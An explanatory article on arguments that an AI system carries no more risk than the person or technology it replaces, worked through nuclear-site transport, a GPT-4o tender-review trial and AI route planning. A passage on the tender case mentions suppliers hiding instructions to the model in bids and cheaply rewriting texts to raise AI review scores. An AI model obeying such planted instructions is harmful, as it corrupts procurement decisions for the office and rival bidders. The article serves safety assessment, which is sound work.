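# Replacement arguments in AI safety cases: showing that an AI system carries no more risk than the person or technology it replaces

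## What it means to argue that a replacement adds no risk

A replacement argument is the claim that an AI system is acceptable to use because it carries no more risk than the person or technology it replaces. Engineers and regulators encounter this argument wherever AI takes over existing work, such as driving, reading mammograms or keeping aircraft apart.

The operator of a nuclear site might want an autonomous vehicle to replace a driver who moves radioactive material between buildings. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, includes this kind of on-site transport among the possible uses of AI. The operator could try to show outright that the autonomous vehicle is safe. It could also argue, more modestly, that the vehicle will do no worse than the driven one,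 whose occasional collisions the site and its regulator have tolerated for years. In this argument, the driver and the driven vehicle are the predecessor, and their record is the baseline.

### From a failure to a harm

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for system safety (Defence Standard 00-56), in which risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Failure is narrower. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), a guide from the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, uses an international standard's definition, under which a unit fails when it can no longer perform a required function or work as intended. A collision on the site road would count as a failure. The amount of harm that follows over a year also depends on exposure, which is how much the vehicle runs,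 and on safeguards, which are anything outside the decision-maker that catches a wrong decision or limits its harm. On the site, these might be a speed limiter, a roadside barrier and the container itself.

A simple model multiplies these together:

R = N × p × (1 − c) × h

N is the exposure (trips a year), p the failure rate (collisions per trip), c the share of failures that the safeguards make harmless, and h the average harm from a failure that gets through. Marginal risk is R with the AI system minus R with the predecessor. A replacement argument must show that this difference is zero or less.

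A replacement can fail less often and still add risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose the driver makes 2,000 trips a year and collides once in 1,000 trips, and safeguards prevent a release in nine collisions out of ten. That gives two collisions and 0.2 releases a year. An autonomous vehicle that collides half as often reduces the expected releases to 0.1 a year. But because the vehicle needs no driver, the site may start running it 6,000 times a year, which raises the figure to 0.3. Or the site may keep to 2,000 trips but also drop the colleague who used to ride along and check the container's straps. If the safeguards then work in only eight collisions out of ten, the figure returns to 0.2, the same as with the human driver.

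The product is also an average, so one accident with ten deaths counts the same as ten accidents with one death each, which some regulators do not accept.

### Where the argument sits: the safety case

The operator would set all this out in a safety case. Defence Standard 00-56 describes one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. "Safe" there means free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, rather than free from all harm.

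*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the autonomous vehicle causes no more releases a year than the human-driven one". Evidence is the material that establishes facts, such as test results, collision logs and simulations. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it can go wrong in many ways. For example, five thousand incident-free trips on a dry test track are evidence, but the case still needs an argument for why they are relevant to a wet site road in January.

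*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case must also state the scope within which it holds, and that its readers should assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The operator of a vehicle that replaces a human driver must therefore show that the vehicle is no worse than the driver. It is not enough that nobody has shown it to be worse, and too little data counts against the operator. The operator also can't rely on one comparison indefinitely, since *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a document that engineers keep up to date from the start of development to decommissioning.

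The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace their spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion and to the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. Regulators in these industries stopped prescribing how to achieve safety and began to set goals, leaving operators to show how they meet them. A replacement argument needs that freedom, because if the rules fixed a vehicle's design, how well the previous driver drove would be irrelevant. The same freedom lets people write bad cases, and Habli and colleagues concede that safety cases can become mere paperwork, as a review found after a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. They also report critics' complaint that safety cases lack robust evidence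 of their effectiveness.

### Why comparison appeals for AI

Engineers normally show that a system does what its specification requires, or else fails safely. This requires a specification that defines the right behaviour for every input. Adelard explains that AI components rarely have one because organisations use them for tasks that call for human judgement, where there may be no single correct response or nobody knows what it is. If engineers could write down the right answer for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. In practice the training data serve as the specification, and they may not match what the designers meant.

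Testing does not make up for the lack of a complete requirement. Inputs such as images and video are too numerous to test exhaustively, and the output can change abruptly between two inputs that look alike, so success on both is little evidence of success on the inputs between them. When nobody can state the requirement in full, a definition of failure that refers to a "required function" also becomes unclear.

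Hence the turn to a baseline. As Lee and colleagues put it, evaluators without a stable ground truth infer safety by comparison, as "no worse than baseline", and their reasoning moves from deduction towards induction and statistics. This avoids much of the difficulty. Nobody needs a theory of correct driving to count collisions, and one can count them in the same way for both vehicles. (It does not avoid all of it: somebody still has to decide what counts as a bad outcome, and in work whose bad outcomes surface years later, or never, the counting is itself hard.)

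Society also already lives with the predecessor's level of risk, so the operator does not have to choose and defend a number. This justification is weaker than it sounds because, as Lee and colleagues observe, many of the human and automated systems used as baselines never went through formal certification. The driver on the nuclear site may have a licence and a clean record, but quite possibly no one ever asked whether one release in five years was tolerable.

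### Other ways to decide how safe is safe enough

The best-known version of the comparative standard is in French transport law, where it is called GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), or GAME, *globalement au moins équivalent* ("overall at least equivalent"). A decree of 9 May 2003 imposed it on urban guided transport, and Boucault (2018), in *Mixing mainline and urban systems*, reports that the same principle sets the maximum acceptable risk for French mainline railways. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains the later decree of 2017 for metros and trams. Under that decree, a new or modified system must give passengers, staff and third parties an overall level of safety at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of systems with comparable functions.

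"Overall" allows some trade-offs. A better device elsewhere, or a stricter maintenance rule, can compensate for a structural weakness. But STRMTG does not let the builders of a tram line count the safety gained when people switch from cars to trams, since that would lower the safety of future trams towards that of roads. They also may not offset a higher risk of derailment or fire, which can hurt many people at once, with fewer accidents to single pedestrians. The level to match can change over time, because the decree allows for advances in good engineering practice.

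An absolute criterion sets a fixed limit on risk, regardless of how much risk the predecessor carried. For example, in a sketch of what a safety case for an advanced general-purpose AI system might contain, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The figure is an illustration, not a proposed limit.

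Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) is a criterion from German railway practice. *Different types of risk analysis* (2018), a blog post on safety-critical software, briefly describes it as requiring that a new technical system not add significantly to the risks people already run. The "minimum" is the yearly death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die. The European railway standard EN 50126 put this rate at about 2 in 10,000. The new system may add only a small fraction to that. MEM therefore also compares risks, but its baseline is this death rate rather than the risk of whatever the system replaces.

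ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a test of each further precaution rather than of the total risk. It comes from British law. In 1949 the Court of Appeal, ruling on the death of a miner in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, held that an employer could decline a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Parliament later used the phrase "reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* finds ALARP both too strict and too lax for immature technology. It can require further reductions after the risk is acceptable, and it can allow a system whose risk is still too high if there is not yet a practicable way to reduce it.

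These criteria can give different results on the nuclear site. The autonomous vehicle, at 0.1 releases a year, passes a plain comparison with the driver, at 0.2, but both fail a fixed limit of 0.05. If the driver's figure were 0.01 and the vehicle's were 0.04, the vehicle would pass the fixed limit but fail the comparison. ALARP requires the operator to fit a cheap bumper if it would halve the collisions, however well the vehicle compares with the driver.

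The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that can arise even when no component has broken, includes GAMAB, MEM, ALARP and positive risk balance among its grounds for accepting a remaining risk. Positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that all four need a benchmark, but not the same one: GAMAB may require the acceptance criteria of comparable established systems, MEM may require population statistics, and ALARP may require an assessment of which further measures are feasible. A developer who matches the predecessor's level of risk has therefore met one of several possible standards, which may or may not be enough.

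### Three reasons to adopt AI, and what each replaces

A replacement argument first needs a predecessor, the person or technology that the AI system replaces. Adelard gives three benefits that might justify using AI in a nuclear plant: the AI performs a function that nothing else could practicably perform (new functionality), does an existing job better (improved performance), or takes over a human operator's task (automation).

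A replacement argument cannot be made for new functionality, because there is nothing to compare it with. Adelard's examples include predicting failures from very large data sets. If no person or program did this before, there is no failure rate to match. Having no system cannot serve as the baseline, because an absent system makes no errors and any error by the new one would count as added risk. The operator can still argue that the function removes larger hazards elsewhere in the plant, but that is an argument from benefits and needs its own evidence. Similarly, French law allows a specific safety study in place of the comparison where no comparable system exists.

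Some of Adelard's new functions are existing tasks at a larger scale, such as running a fleet of vehicles too large to staff with human drivers. The comparison partly works for these functions, because a human record exists for a single trip but not for that many trips. In the model above, the result depends heavily on the number of trips.

A claim that an AI system improves performance always compares it with an existing solution. Adelard thinks an AI system is unlikely to outperform the existing solution on all inputs. It also doubts that a marginal gain on some inputs could satisfy the requirement that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) if the system brings significant new ways to fail.

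The replacement argument suits automation best, because the AI system does not have to be better at the task than the person it replaces. On the nuclear site, the benefit may be that nobody sits next to radioactive material any more, so the vehicle only has to drive as safely as the driver did. But Adelard also counts the risk of recovering the vehicle. If it breaks down and a crew must walk in to retrieve it, their exposure may exceed what the driver used to receive.

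### Person, machine or earlier version

The predecessor may be a human decision-maker, a conventional technology or an earlier version of the AI system itself, and the comparison is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

Human predecessors are usually the least well documented, and people may dispute that they are predecessors at all. Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, argued in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) that one could use GAMAB to compare automated driving with the average driver, but could as easily call automated driving a fundamentally new technology that replaces nobody. French practice leans towards the second, stricter reading. STRMTG's comparison method for automated road transport requires the reference to be another automated road system, with some latitude for shared components, so a safety case for a driverless shuttle cannot simply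 compare it with a bus driver.

Conventional technology is a firmer basis for comparison, because engineers wrote a specification for it and operators have kept records of its performance. STRMTG asks for at least two years in service with good results before a system can serve as a reference. The replacement must also meet a higher standard, and Adelard expects that an AI system will struggle to meet ALARP where conventional software already does the job adequately and reliably.

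When a new version of an AI system replaces an earlier one, the earlier version's good record does not carry over, even though both do the same work on the same kind of inputs and the old logs are available. Retraining changes behaviour across all inputs, including those the old version handled correctly, and Adelard warns that nobody can feasibly predict the changes. The developer therefore has to test again, far more widely than after a repair to ordinary software. The owner of an application often does not choose when the replacement happens. Many applications run on a language model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues note that this company may update the model without notice, so one version can replace another before anyone has compared the two.

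## The steps of the argument, and a government tender case that uses it

### One inequality and six premises

Once an organisation has chosen a predecessor, its replacement argument comes down to one inequality: R_new ≤ R_old. The model used above for the nuclear site had a single failure rate and a single average harm. That is too coarse for most work, since people and AI systems fail in several ways and some failures cost far more than others. A fuller version adds up the types of failure one at a time:

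R = N × Σ p(1 − d)s

R is still the expected harm in a year and N the exposure, counted here in decisions. Each type of failure now has its own p (its chance per decision), d (the chance that the safeguards catch it) and s (the harm if they don't). The symbols d and s replace the earlier c and h. Σ means the sum of p(1 − d)s over all types of failure.

An invented government office evaluates 1,000 tenders (suppliers' written bids for contracts) a year. Its reviewers make two kinds of mistake. In 5% of tenders, they add up the scores wrongly. Colleagues catch 90% of these errors, and each of the rest costs £2,000. In 0.5% of tenders, they miss a defect that should have disqualified the bid. Colleagues catch 80% of these, and each of the rest costs £100,000. The scoring errors therefore cost the office £10,000 a year and the missed defects £100,000. Replacing the reviewers with an AI system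 cuts the rate of scoring errors to 2% but doubles the rate of missed defects to 1%. The total failure rate falls from 5.5% to 3%, but R rises from £110,000 to £204,000.

For test results to establish the inequality, six things have to be true:

1. The AI system does the same task as the predecessor, under the same conditions. Otherwise the two sets of figures describe different work.
2. Somebody knows the predecessor's risk and has good reason to accept it. Without a figure for R_old there is nothing to compare with, and matching a risk that nobody should have accepted justifies little.
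3. The comparison matches failures type by type. This includes types that the predecessor never had, for which the old p is zero.
4. The safeguards still work, so d has not fallen for any type of failure that matters.
5. The comparison counts exposure, because N multiplies everything else.
6. The AI system's performance lasts. A test measures how the system behaved last month, but R_new is about the coming years.

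A test that compares only the total p leaves three of these premises without support: matched failure types, working safeguards and counted exposure. Costlier errors cancel out the lower failure rate in the invented office, just as extra trips or weaker safeguards did on the nuclear site. (The route-planning case turns on the safeguards.)

Not every premise has to hold exactly. If exposure doubles, the inequality still holds as long as the AI system at least halves the expected harm per decision. But then whoever makes the argument has to measure both and calculate the overall risk, because showing that the AI system errs less often is no longer enough.

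The sum also needs a common unit of harm. The example used money, but often there is no common unit. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's science agency CSIRO, treats R as a list of separate risks: performance, reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, compliance, cost and resilience. One system counts as better only if it is no worse on any of the dimensions an evaluator has selected and strictly better on at least one. If the AI system is fairer but less secure, the two systems cannot be ranked until further tests or assumptions resolve the trade-off. This rule is stricter than adding everything up, and it prevents a large cost saving from offsetting a loss of security.

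### Why the premises need stating

In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, written at Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the term "substitution" for the central step of a replacement argument. The engineer turns a claim about one object into a claim about an equivalent object, so "the old process is acceptable" becomes "the new process is acceptable". This step is only as strong as the side claim that explains why the two objects are equivalent for the purpose at hand, and the six premises spell out that side claim. Bloomfield and colleagues say they often leave side claims out of their own diagrams to save space, but that a real safety case would have to state and justify them.

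They also describe two ways to attack such a step, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false, such as evidence that the AI reviewer overlooks more disqualifying defects than a person does. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the conclusion without showing that it is false. For example, if the test cases were much easier than real ones, the test would no longer be a reason to think that the AI reviewer is as good as the human, although it might still be. Most of the difficulties in the tender case below are undercutting defeaters.

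Small doubts about each premise add up quickly, so being fairly confident in each one can still leave considerable doubt about the whole argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, which had seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a reader needed to be 99.3% confident in each part. By the same arithmetic, somebody who is 90% sure of each of six premises, with unrelated doubts about each, should be only 53% sure that all six hold. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on this chain-like structure, and that a case with several different lines of support for the same claim might do better. The 53% figure is also somewhat too low for replacement arguments, because a shortfall in one premise can sometimes be offset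 by a surplus in another.

### A pattern for work without right answers

The inequality is hard to establish for tender evaluation because nobody can say with certainty which scores are failures. Lee and colleagues, four of whom also worked on MARIA, offer a reusable argument for such cases. They call it the marginal-risk pattern without ground truth, where ground truth is a record of the right answers. Its top claim is that an AI system is at least as safe as some comparator for a given task, as judged by proxy metrics, which are measurable stand-ins for the risk itself.

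Three arguments support the claim. In the comparative argument, evaluators give both systems the same task in the same setting, look for differences that could bias the result, and generalise from what they observe. In the statistical argument, they limit the role of chance by showing, with a stated level of confidence α, that the difference Δ between the systems is no larger than a tolerance δ. This is a non-inferiority test with margin δ. In the normative argument, they explain why the comparator is a suitable benchmark, for instance because policy recognises it or because it has a good record in use. These arguments cover the first two premises fairly well, at least in theory. The pattern has no specific requirements for exposure, and updates are covered in a separate pattern for systems that keep changing.

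Lee and colleagues sort the proxies into three families, with expert panels as a supplement:

| Family | What evaluators measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Whether the system gives stable answers that agree with other judges | Agreement with human experts; the same score after someone rewords or reformats the input |
| Capability | Whether the system is competent at the parts of the task that bear on safety | Stress tests of reasoning; keeping to constraints; refusing when it should |
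| Games | How the systems behave against or alongside an opponent | Attack and defence exercises; tasks in which two judges must reach agreement |

All of these measure harm only indirectly. For the first family, Chen and colleagues count a more consistent and predictable system as less risky, but a reviewer who gives every bid three out of five is perfectly consistent and useless. They treat capability both as evidence that a system does its job and as a sign of how much harm it could do if nobody controlled it, so it isn't obvious whether a higher score should raise or lower the estimate of risk. Chen and colleagues suggest games in which two systems duel, each trying to change the other's beliefs, but neither they nor Lee and colleagues report using games in their case studies.

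Proxies are acceptable because right answers may not exist. Lee and colleagues point out that tenders have no definitively correct scores, only earlier human judgements that vary with the reviewer and the context. Chen and colleagues give four reasons why a right answer can be missing. It may be unknowable. When a court detains a defendant, for example, nobody can learn what that person would have done on bail. It may arrive late, as when fraud by an approved supplier is discovered years after the award. It may take too much effort to obtain. Three experts could reach a very reliable verdict on a research paper by spending five hours each on it, but this isn't feasible for every paper submitted. Or an organisation may decline to collect it, perhaps because it doesn't want to know how accurate its own reviewers are.

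These reasons for using a proxy are not equally strong. Measurement is impossible only when the answer is unknowable, and a withheld answer is a weak reason to use a proxy. Tenders involve a mixture, because an office can check how its chosen supplier performed but can never find out how the losing bidders would have performed.

### The tender trial

Lee and colleagues apply the pattern to a pilot system for government tenders. In the existing process, two people independently score each submission on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk, and they settle any discrepancy by discussion or through a third party. The pilot replaces one of these people with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The model receives the tender, policy documents and scoring rubrics, and produces a structured assessment with reasons.

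The team sensibly chose not to train the model on past tenders. If it had, the model would have learned to imitate earlier reviewers, and any agreement with human reviewers would have come partly from that training. Chen and colleagues also warn that comparisons based on agreement may be invalid if one system has learned from the other's data.

For the trial, Lee and colleagues prepared 200 synthetic tender cases from historical scoring rubrics. A human pair and a mixed pair of one human and the AI system assessed the same cases under the same protocol. The team lists three measurements: agreement between reviewers, deviations in fairness, and the quality of the written justifications. They give figures only for inconsistency between reviewers, which averaged 3.0% for the human pair and 2.8% for the mixed pair. They conclude that the marginal risk is −0.2%, so the new process is no worse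 than the old one and slightly better.

They then make the statistical argument that, with 95% confidence, the 2.8% is below the 5% tolerance set in advance. They leave out the normative argument, reasoning that procurement policy already accepts the two-person process as a standard. They conclude that government offices can safely adopt the AI-based process, either alongside the human one or as a partial replacement, and recommend continued monitoring of agreement and fairness.

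### How much a difference of 0.2 points shows

Lee and colleagues do not define inconsistency. It may not be a count of cases, since 0.2% of 200 cases is 0.4 and 2.8% is 5.6, and neither is a whole number. It could be an average gap between scores, for example. Without the definition, readers can't tell what a 3% inconsistency would look like on an actual tender, or whether it would ever change who wins.

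A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, gives an idea of the uncertainty. Suppose that the two figures are shares of cases, and treat them as coming from two independent samples of 200. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.030 × 0.970/200 + 0.028 × 0.972/200) ≈ 0.0168, or about 1.7 percentage points.

The 95% interval around −0.2 runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 points, so the data are compatible with an AI reviewer that removes nearly all the inconsistency and with one that doubles it. This calculation treats the samples as independent, although both pairs assessed the same cases. If the same tenders were difficult for both pairs, a case-by-case analysis would give a narrower interval, but that requires the individual results. Lee and colleagues say they used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing samples from the data, but the text gives only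 a confidence level and no interval.

"No worse" can still be a fair conclusion from an uncertain difference if the margin is sensible. Here the margin is unclear because Lee and colleagues apply the 5% tolerance to two different quantities. They define the marginal risk as a difference, −0.2%, and their pattern requires a difference to stay within the tolerance. But they compare the tolerance with 2.8%, the mixed pair's own rate of inconsistency.

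If the tolerance is a permitted difference, the trial passes even on the rough calculation, since +3.1 percentage points is below 5. But the test is then very easy to pass, because it would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%, more than two and a half times the old level. A margin larger than the baseline rate stretches the meaning of "no worse".

If the tolerance is instead a ceiling on the rate, the test no longer compares the process with the human pair. A process at 4.9% would pass whether the humans' rate was 3% or 0.3%. The evidence also looks weaker on this reading. If 2.8% is treated as a share of 200 cases, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small proportions, gives a 95% range of about 1.3% to 6.1%, which includes the ceiling. A different measure of inconsistency might give a narrower range, so this doesn't prove that the reported confidence is wrong.

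### Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong

A larger trial with a stricter margin would fix the statistics. It would not fix the measure. Suppose for simplicity that reviewers only pass or fail a bid. Let a be the share of bids that the first reviewer gets wrong, b the share that the second gets wrong, and q the share that both get wrong. When both are wrong they give the same verdict, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

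disagreement = a + b − 2q

The error rates in this example are invented, but they produce exactly the two inconsistency figures from the trial. If two people each get 2% of bids wrong, and both are wrong on the same 0.5%, they disagree on 3.0%. An AI system then replaces one of them. It gets 4% wrong, and both it and the remaining person are wrong on the same 1.6%, so they disagree on 2.8%. Measured inconsistency falls, even though the AI system makes twice as many errors as the person it replaced and the number of errors that neither reviewer notices more than triples.

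But disagreement is also part of the safeguard. In a similar review process that Chen and colleagues describe, each reviewer scores an application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third reviewer steps in if the weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, say one full point. Less disagreement could therefore mean that reviewers make fewer errors (a lower p), which reduces the risk, or that the process catches fewer of them (a lower d), which raises it. The inconsistency figure alone isn't enough to determine which has happened.

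Different set-ups of the same AI model can agree on an answer that differs from a human's. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups with different prompts and output formats, and compared the results with labels from human coders. All eight set-ups gave the same label to 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, but on 191 of those 908 (21%), that label differed from the human one. Yorke says these cases don't establish who was right, because some human labels may be mistaken and some questions fit two topics. But they do show that eight matching answers from one model are not eight independent judgements, which would matter a great deal if an office replaced both reviewers with copies of the same system.

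The evidence for a mixed pair points partly the other way. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of research papers. The correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, while AI reviewers correlated with each other at 0.49. If AI and human reviewers judge so differently, they may also make different mistakes, and a mixed pair could then catch more errors than two people do, though it would also disagree more. In their own earlier case study of document review, Chen and colleagues found that agreement between human and AI reviewers was moderate and generally lower than between two humans, which they took as a sign that the AI system needed calibration. They may be right, but calibrating an AI reviewer until it agrees with the human reviewer can also remove the reason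 for having a second opinion.

AI scores that differ from human scores may simply be worse. In the peer-review data, averaged human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, against 71% for averaged AI scores. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because the people who decide on papers normally rely on human reviews, so this is another case of using agreement with human judgement as a substitute for correctness.

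The tender trial could have produced better evidence. Its cases were synthetic, so the team could have planted defects in some of them, such as an expired certificate or a price that doesn't add up, and counted how many each pair missed. This would have measured some failures directly, though it wouldn't have settled whether a bid deserves a three or a four for value. Chen and colleagues recommend saving scarce expert checks for critical or high-risk cases when human and AI reviewers disagree. This saves expert time but misses the errors that both reviewers share. An office might find some of these by also sending an expert a random sample of the verdicts on which the reviewers agreed.

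### The rest of the tender claim

Lee and colleagues aim to show that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. Inconsistency is relevant mainly to reliability, and the other premises have even less support.

In the trial, the reviewers in each pair worked independently. Lee and colleagues say that in the intended use, the AI system assists the remaining human by supplying an assessment and its justification. A person who reads a well-argued score before choosing their own may choose one closer to it. The two would then agree more often than in the trial for a reason unrelated to accuracy, and the second reviewer would be less of a safeguard.

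AI and human reviewers also fail in different ways. An AI reviewer is open to prompt injection, in which a supplier hides instructions to the model in the text of a bid. Chen and colleagues list this among the new risks in their document-review case, along with leaks of confidential data. A supplier could also raise its score without breaking any rules. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that an automatic rewriting procedure raised papers' AI review scores through cosmetic changes alone, for about 25 cents a paper. Polish sways human reviewers too, but bidders can privately test drafts on a widely available model, which they can't do with the person who will score them. Chen and colleagues also saw mild shifts in scoring that could favour large vendors. A small average inconsistency could conceal such a shift if the differences always ran in the same direction.

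The case study relied on the assumption that the AI system "does not introduce qualitatively new risks that overwhelm existing safeguards". The assumption is reasonable, and stating it explicitly is a strength of MARIA. But it covers much of what a buyer would want the safety case to show, and comparing scores can't establish it.

The performance also might not last, even if OpenAI never changes the model. Yorke ran one of her set-ups five times with identical settings, and on average any two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels. Her task was not tender evaluation, so the figure doesn't apply directly. But variation of that size would change five or six verdicts in 200, while the difference between the human pair and the mixed pair was less than half a verdict. Changes to the prompt had a larger effect. Her eight set-ups matched the human labels about equally often, between 68.2% and 70.3% of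 the time, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. An office that rewords its instructions might therefore get the same average accuracy but choose different suppliers.

Exposure is perhaps the least worrying premise here, because reading tenders faster does not bring an office more of them. The office might, however, use the time saved to send more kinds of contract through the same process, including kinds that the 200 cases did not cover. The baseline is more worrying. Lee and colleagues dropped the normative argument because procurement policy already accepts the human process, but Chen and colleagues note that such processes usually count as acceptable because they have caused no major failure or because nobody has a better alternative. Estimating R_old would require knowing how often human reviewers choose the wrong supplier, but the trial measured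 only how often two of them are inconsistent with each other.

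## Route planning: when a wrong AI decision does no more harm than a wrong human one

On a nuclear site, a bad routing decision usually has to get past a strong container, a speed limiter and a barrier before it hurts anyone, whereas in a tender office a mistake that both reviewers miss goes straight into the contract. If the site's safeguards work equally well no matter who made the decision, the operator can let an AI system make the decisions while knowing fairly little about it. But if safety also depends on the decision-maker's good sense, the operator needs to know a great deal about both the AI system and the person it replaces.

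A hypothetical site moves radioactive waste by truck between its buildings. The drivers stay, but an AI planner replaces the person who chooses each truck's route and departure time. The planner controls a simple operational task that might otherwise go to a human operator. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) includes this general kind of use among those that could matter to the nuclear industry.

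The human planner works at a desk, so replacing them with an AI doesn't reduce anyone's exposure to radiation. The *AI Strategy* of Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, gives fewer hazardous tasks for staff as one reason to adopt AI. Another is more efficient plants that can retrieve and treat waste faster. That reason fits route planning better, and for a planner it probably means more trips.

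Adelard sets out several claims that an operator could make about an AI component that sometimes fails. The operator could claim that the system tolerates the failures (Case A below), that other equipment and people stop them from causing harm (Case B), or that the AI prevents bigger risks than it creates. The last of these is an argument from benefits, not a replacement argument.

### Case A: the site can tolerate any route

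Suppose three roads connect the waste store to the treatment building. The container can survive a crash at twice the speed that the trucks' limiters allow, and concrete barriers keep the trucks away from the fuel tanks. The engineers who wrote the safety case estimated the chance of a release on each road, at 1, 2 and 4 per million trips, and showed that the site could accept up to 5. Their case therefore did not depend on anyone choosing the best road.

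Let H(r) be the chance of a release on road r, and π(r) the share of trips that a planner sends along it. The average chance of a release per trip is then

Σ π(r)H(r) ≤ max H(r) = 4 per million

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the site stays below 5 per million whichever routes the planner chooses. This argument doesn't depend on the AI planner's error rate or training data, and it would hold even if the routes were chosen at random.

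Adelard explains that such a system does not need to check whether the AI's output is correct, because it continues to operate safely whatever the output is. Updates are not a concern either, because a new version of the planner may choose differently but still only among the same three roads. Adelard would limit AI that keeps learning after deployment to applications like this, where the site can tolerate any future behaviour.

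However, a ceiling on the risk does not by itself show that the AI carries no more risk than the person it replaces. A wrong choice by the AI does no more harm than the same choice by a person, but the AI may make wrong choices more often. Suppose the person sent 90% of trips along the safest road and 10% along the middle one, which gives 1.1 releases per million trips. An AI planner that chose at random would give about 2.3. Both rates are well within the safety case, but the marginal risk is positive, so a strict replacement argument fails.

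Showing that every route is tolerable is also not enough to satisfy ALARP. Adelard points out that a random number generator with bounded outputs would pass the same test, so the operator must also show that the AI is preferable to conventional alternatives. On this site the obvious alternative is a few lines of code that always pick the safest open road, and it would be hard to make the AI safer than that.

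Case A therefore needs a little evidence about the AI planner. The engineers already know the risk on each road, so they only need to know how often the planner uses each one. They could roughly estimate this from a few hundred typical requests and compare it with the person's old log, without waiting for a rare accident.

### What to check before relying on the safeguards

Case A fails if the AI planner can choose something that the safeguards were not designed for. Adelard describes three kinds of limit that can prevent this: the design of the AI component, conventional software or hardware that restricts its output, and physical constraints. For example, a planner designed to return only the number 1, 2 or 3 can send a truck only along one of three routes. If the planner instead writes instructions to the driver in ordinary English, it might tell them to cut through the visitors' car park.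 To prevent that, the site could have a simple program reject any plan that doesn't match an approved road, or put a locked gate across the car park entrance. Each of these limits needs its own evidence, but engineers have long experience of producing such evidence for physical barriers like gates.

Routes that are safe one at a time may be unsafe together. Adelard gives the example of an AI system that adjusts control settings within a fixed range, which is acceptable only if every combination of settings is safe. Two trucks might each have a safe route but meet on a narrow bend. Or the planner might send ten trucks a day past the same office when the safety case assumed two, and the people inside would receive a larger dose. The limit of 5 per million applies to a single trip, so it doesn't determine how many trips the site can accept in a year.

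The list of routes may also depend on undocumented human judgement. For example, the engineers may have analysed only three roads because no sensible person would use the fourth, which runs past the canteen. If so, the safety case relied on the human planner after all. Reviewers can check for this by asking why each road is on the list and why others are missing.

The new software might also control one of the safeguards. If it sets the trucks' speed limits as well as their routes, one fault could produce both a bad route and a dangerous speed. The planner may also produce no route, leaving loaded trucks standing in the yard, so the safety case has to cover the risks of waiting as well as driving.

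Adelard expects this approach to work only where the possible outputs are simple or are limited by physical constraints. One of its examples is an autonomous vehicle or robot that cannot leave a particular area and cannot cause a hazard inside it. Adelard thinks nobody is likely to be able to list all the possible actions of a highly autonomous system, let alone show that each is safe.

On some sites, a bad route could cause harm, but each route can be checked before anybody drives it. Adelard describes systems in which AI searches a huge range of solutions and conventional tools verify them, for instance by trying a sequence of actions on a digital twin (a computer model of the real system). On the waste site, a program could check each plan against the weight limits of bridges, the opening hours of gates and the positions of other trucks. The AI planner could then be wrong quite often and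 waste only computing time. This works if the program checks for everything that can make a route dangerous, but it will miss any danger that nobody thought to specify.

### Case B: the site relies on the planner's judgement

On another site, the choice of route may be a safeguard. Suppose one road runs under a crane whose load would crush the container if it fell, and another passes an office that 300 people leave at five o'clock. The safety case assumes that the planner keeps trucks away from the crane during lifts and from the office at closing time. A colleague of the planner checks and approves each plan before it goes to a driver. Adelard calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and considers it the most realistic for AI in the nuclear industry.

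The operator now has to compare failure rates. The figures in this example are invented. The person gets 2 plans in 1,000 wrong and the checker catches 90% of them, so 0.2 wrong plans per 1,000 reach a driver. The AI planner gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, but the checker catches 60% of those, so 0.4 reach a driver. Twice as many wrong plans reach drivers with the AI, even though it makes half as many errors, because the checker misses 40% of the AI's errors and only 10% of the person's.

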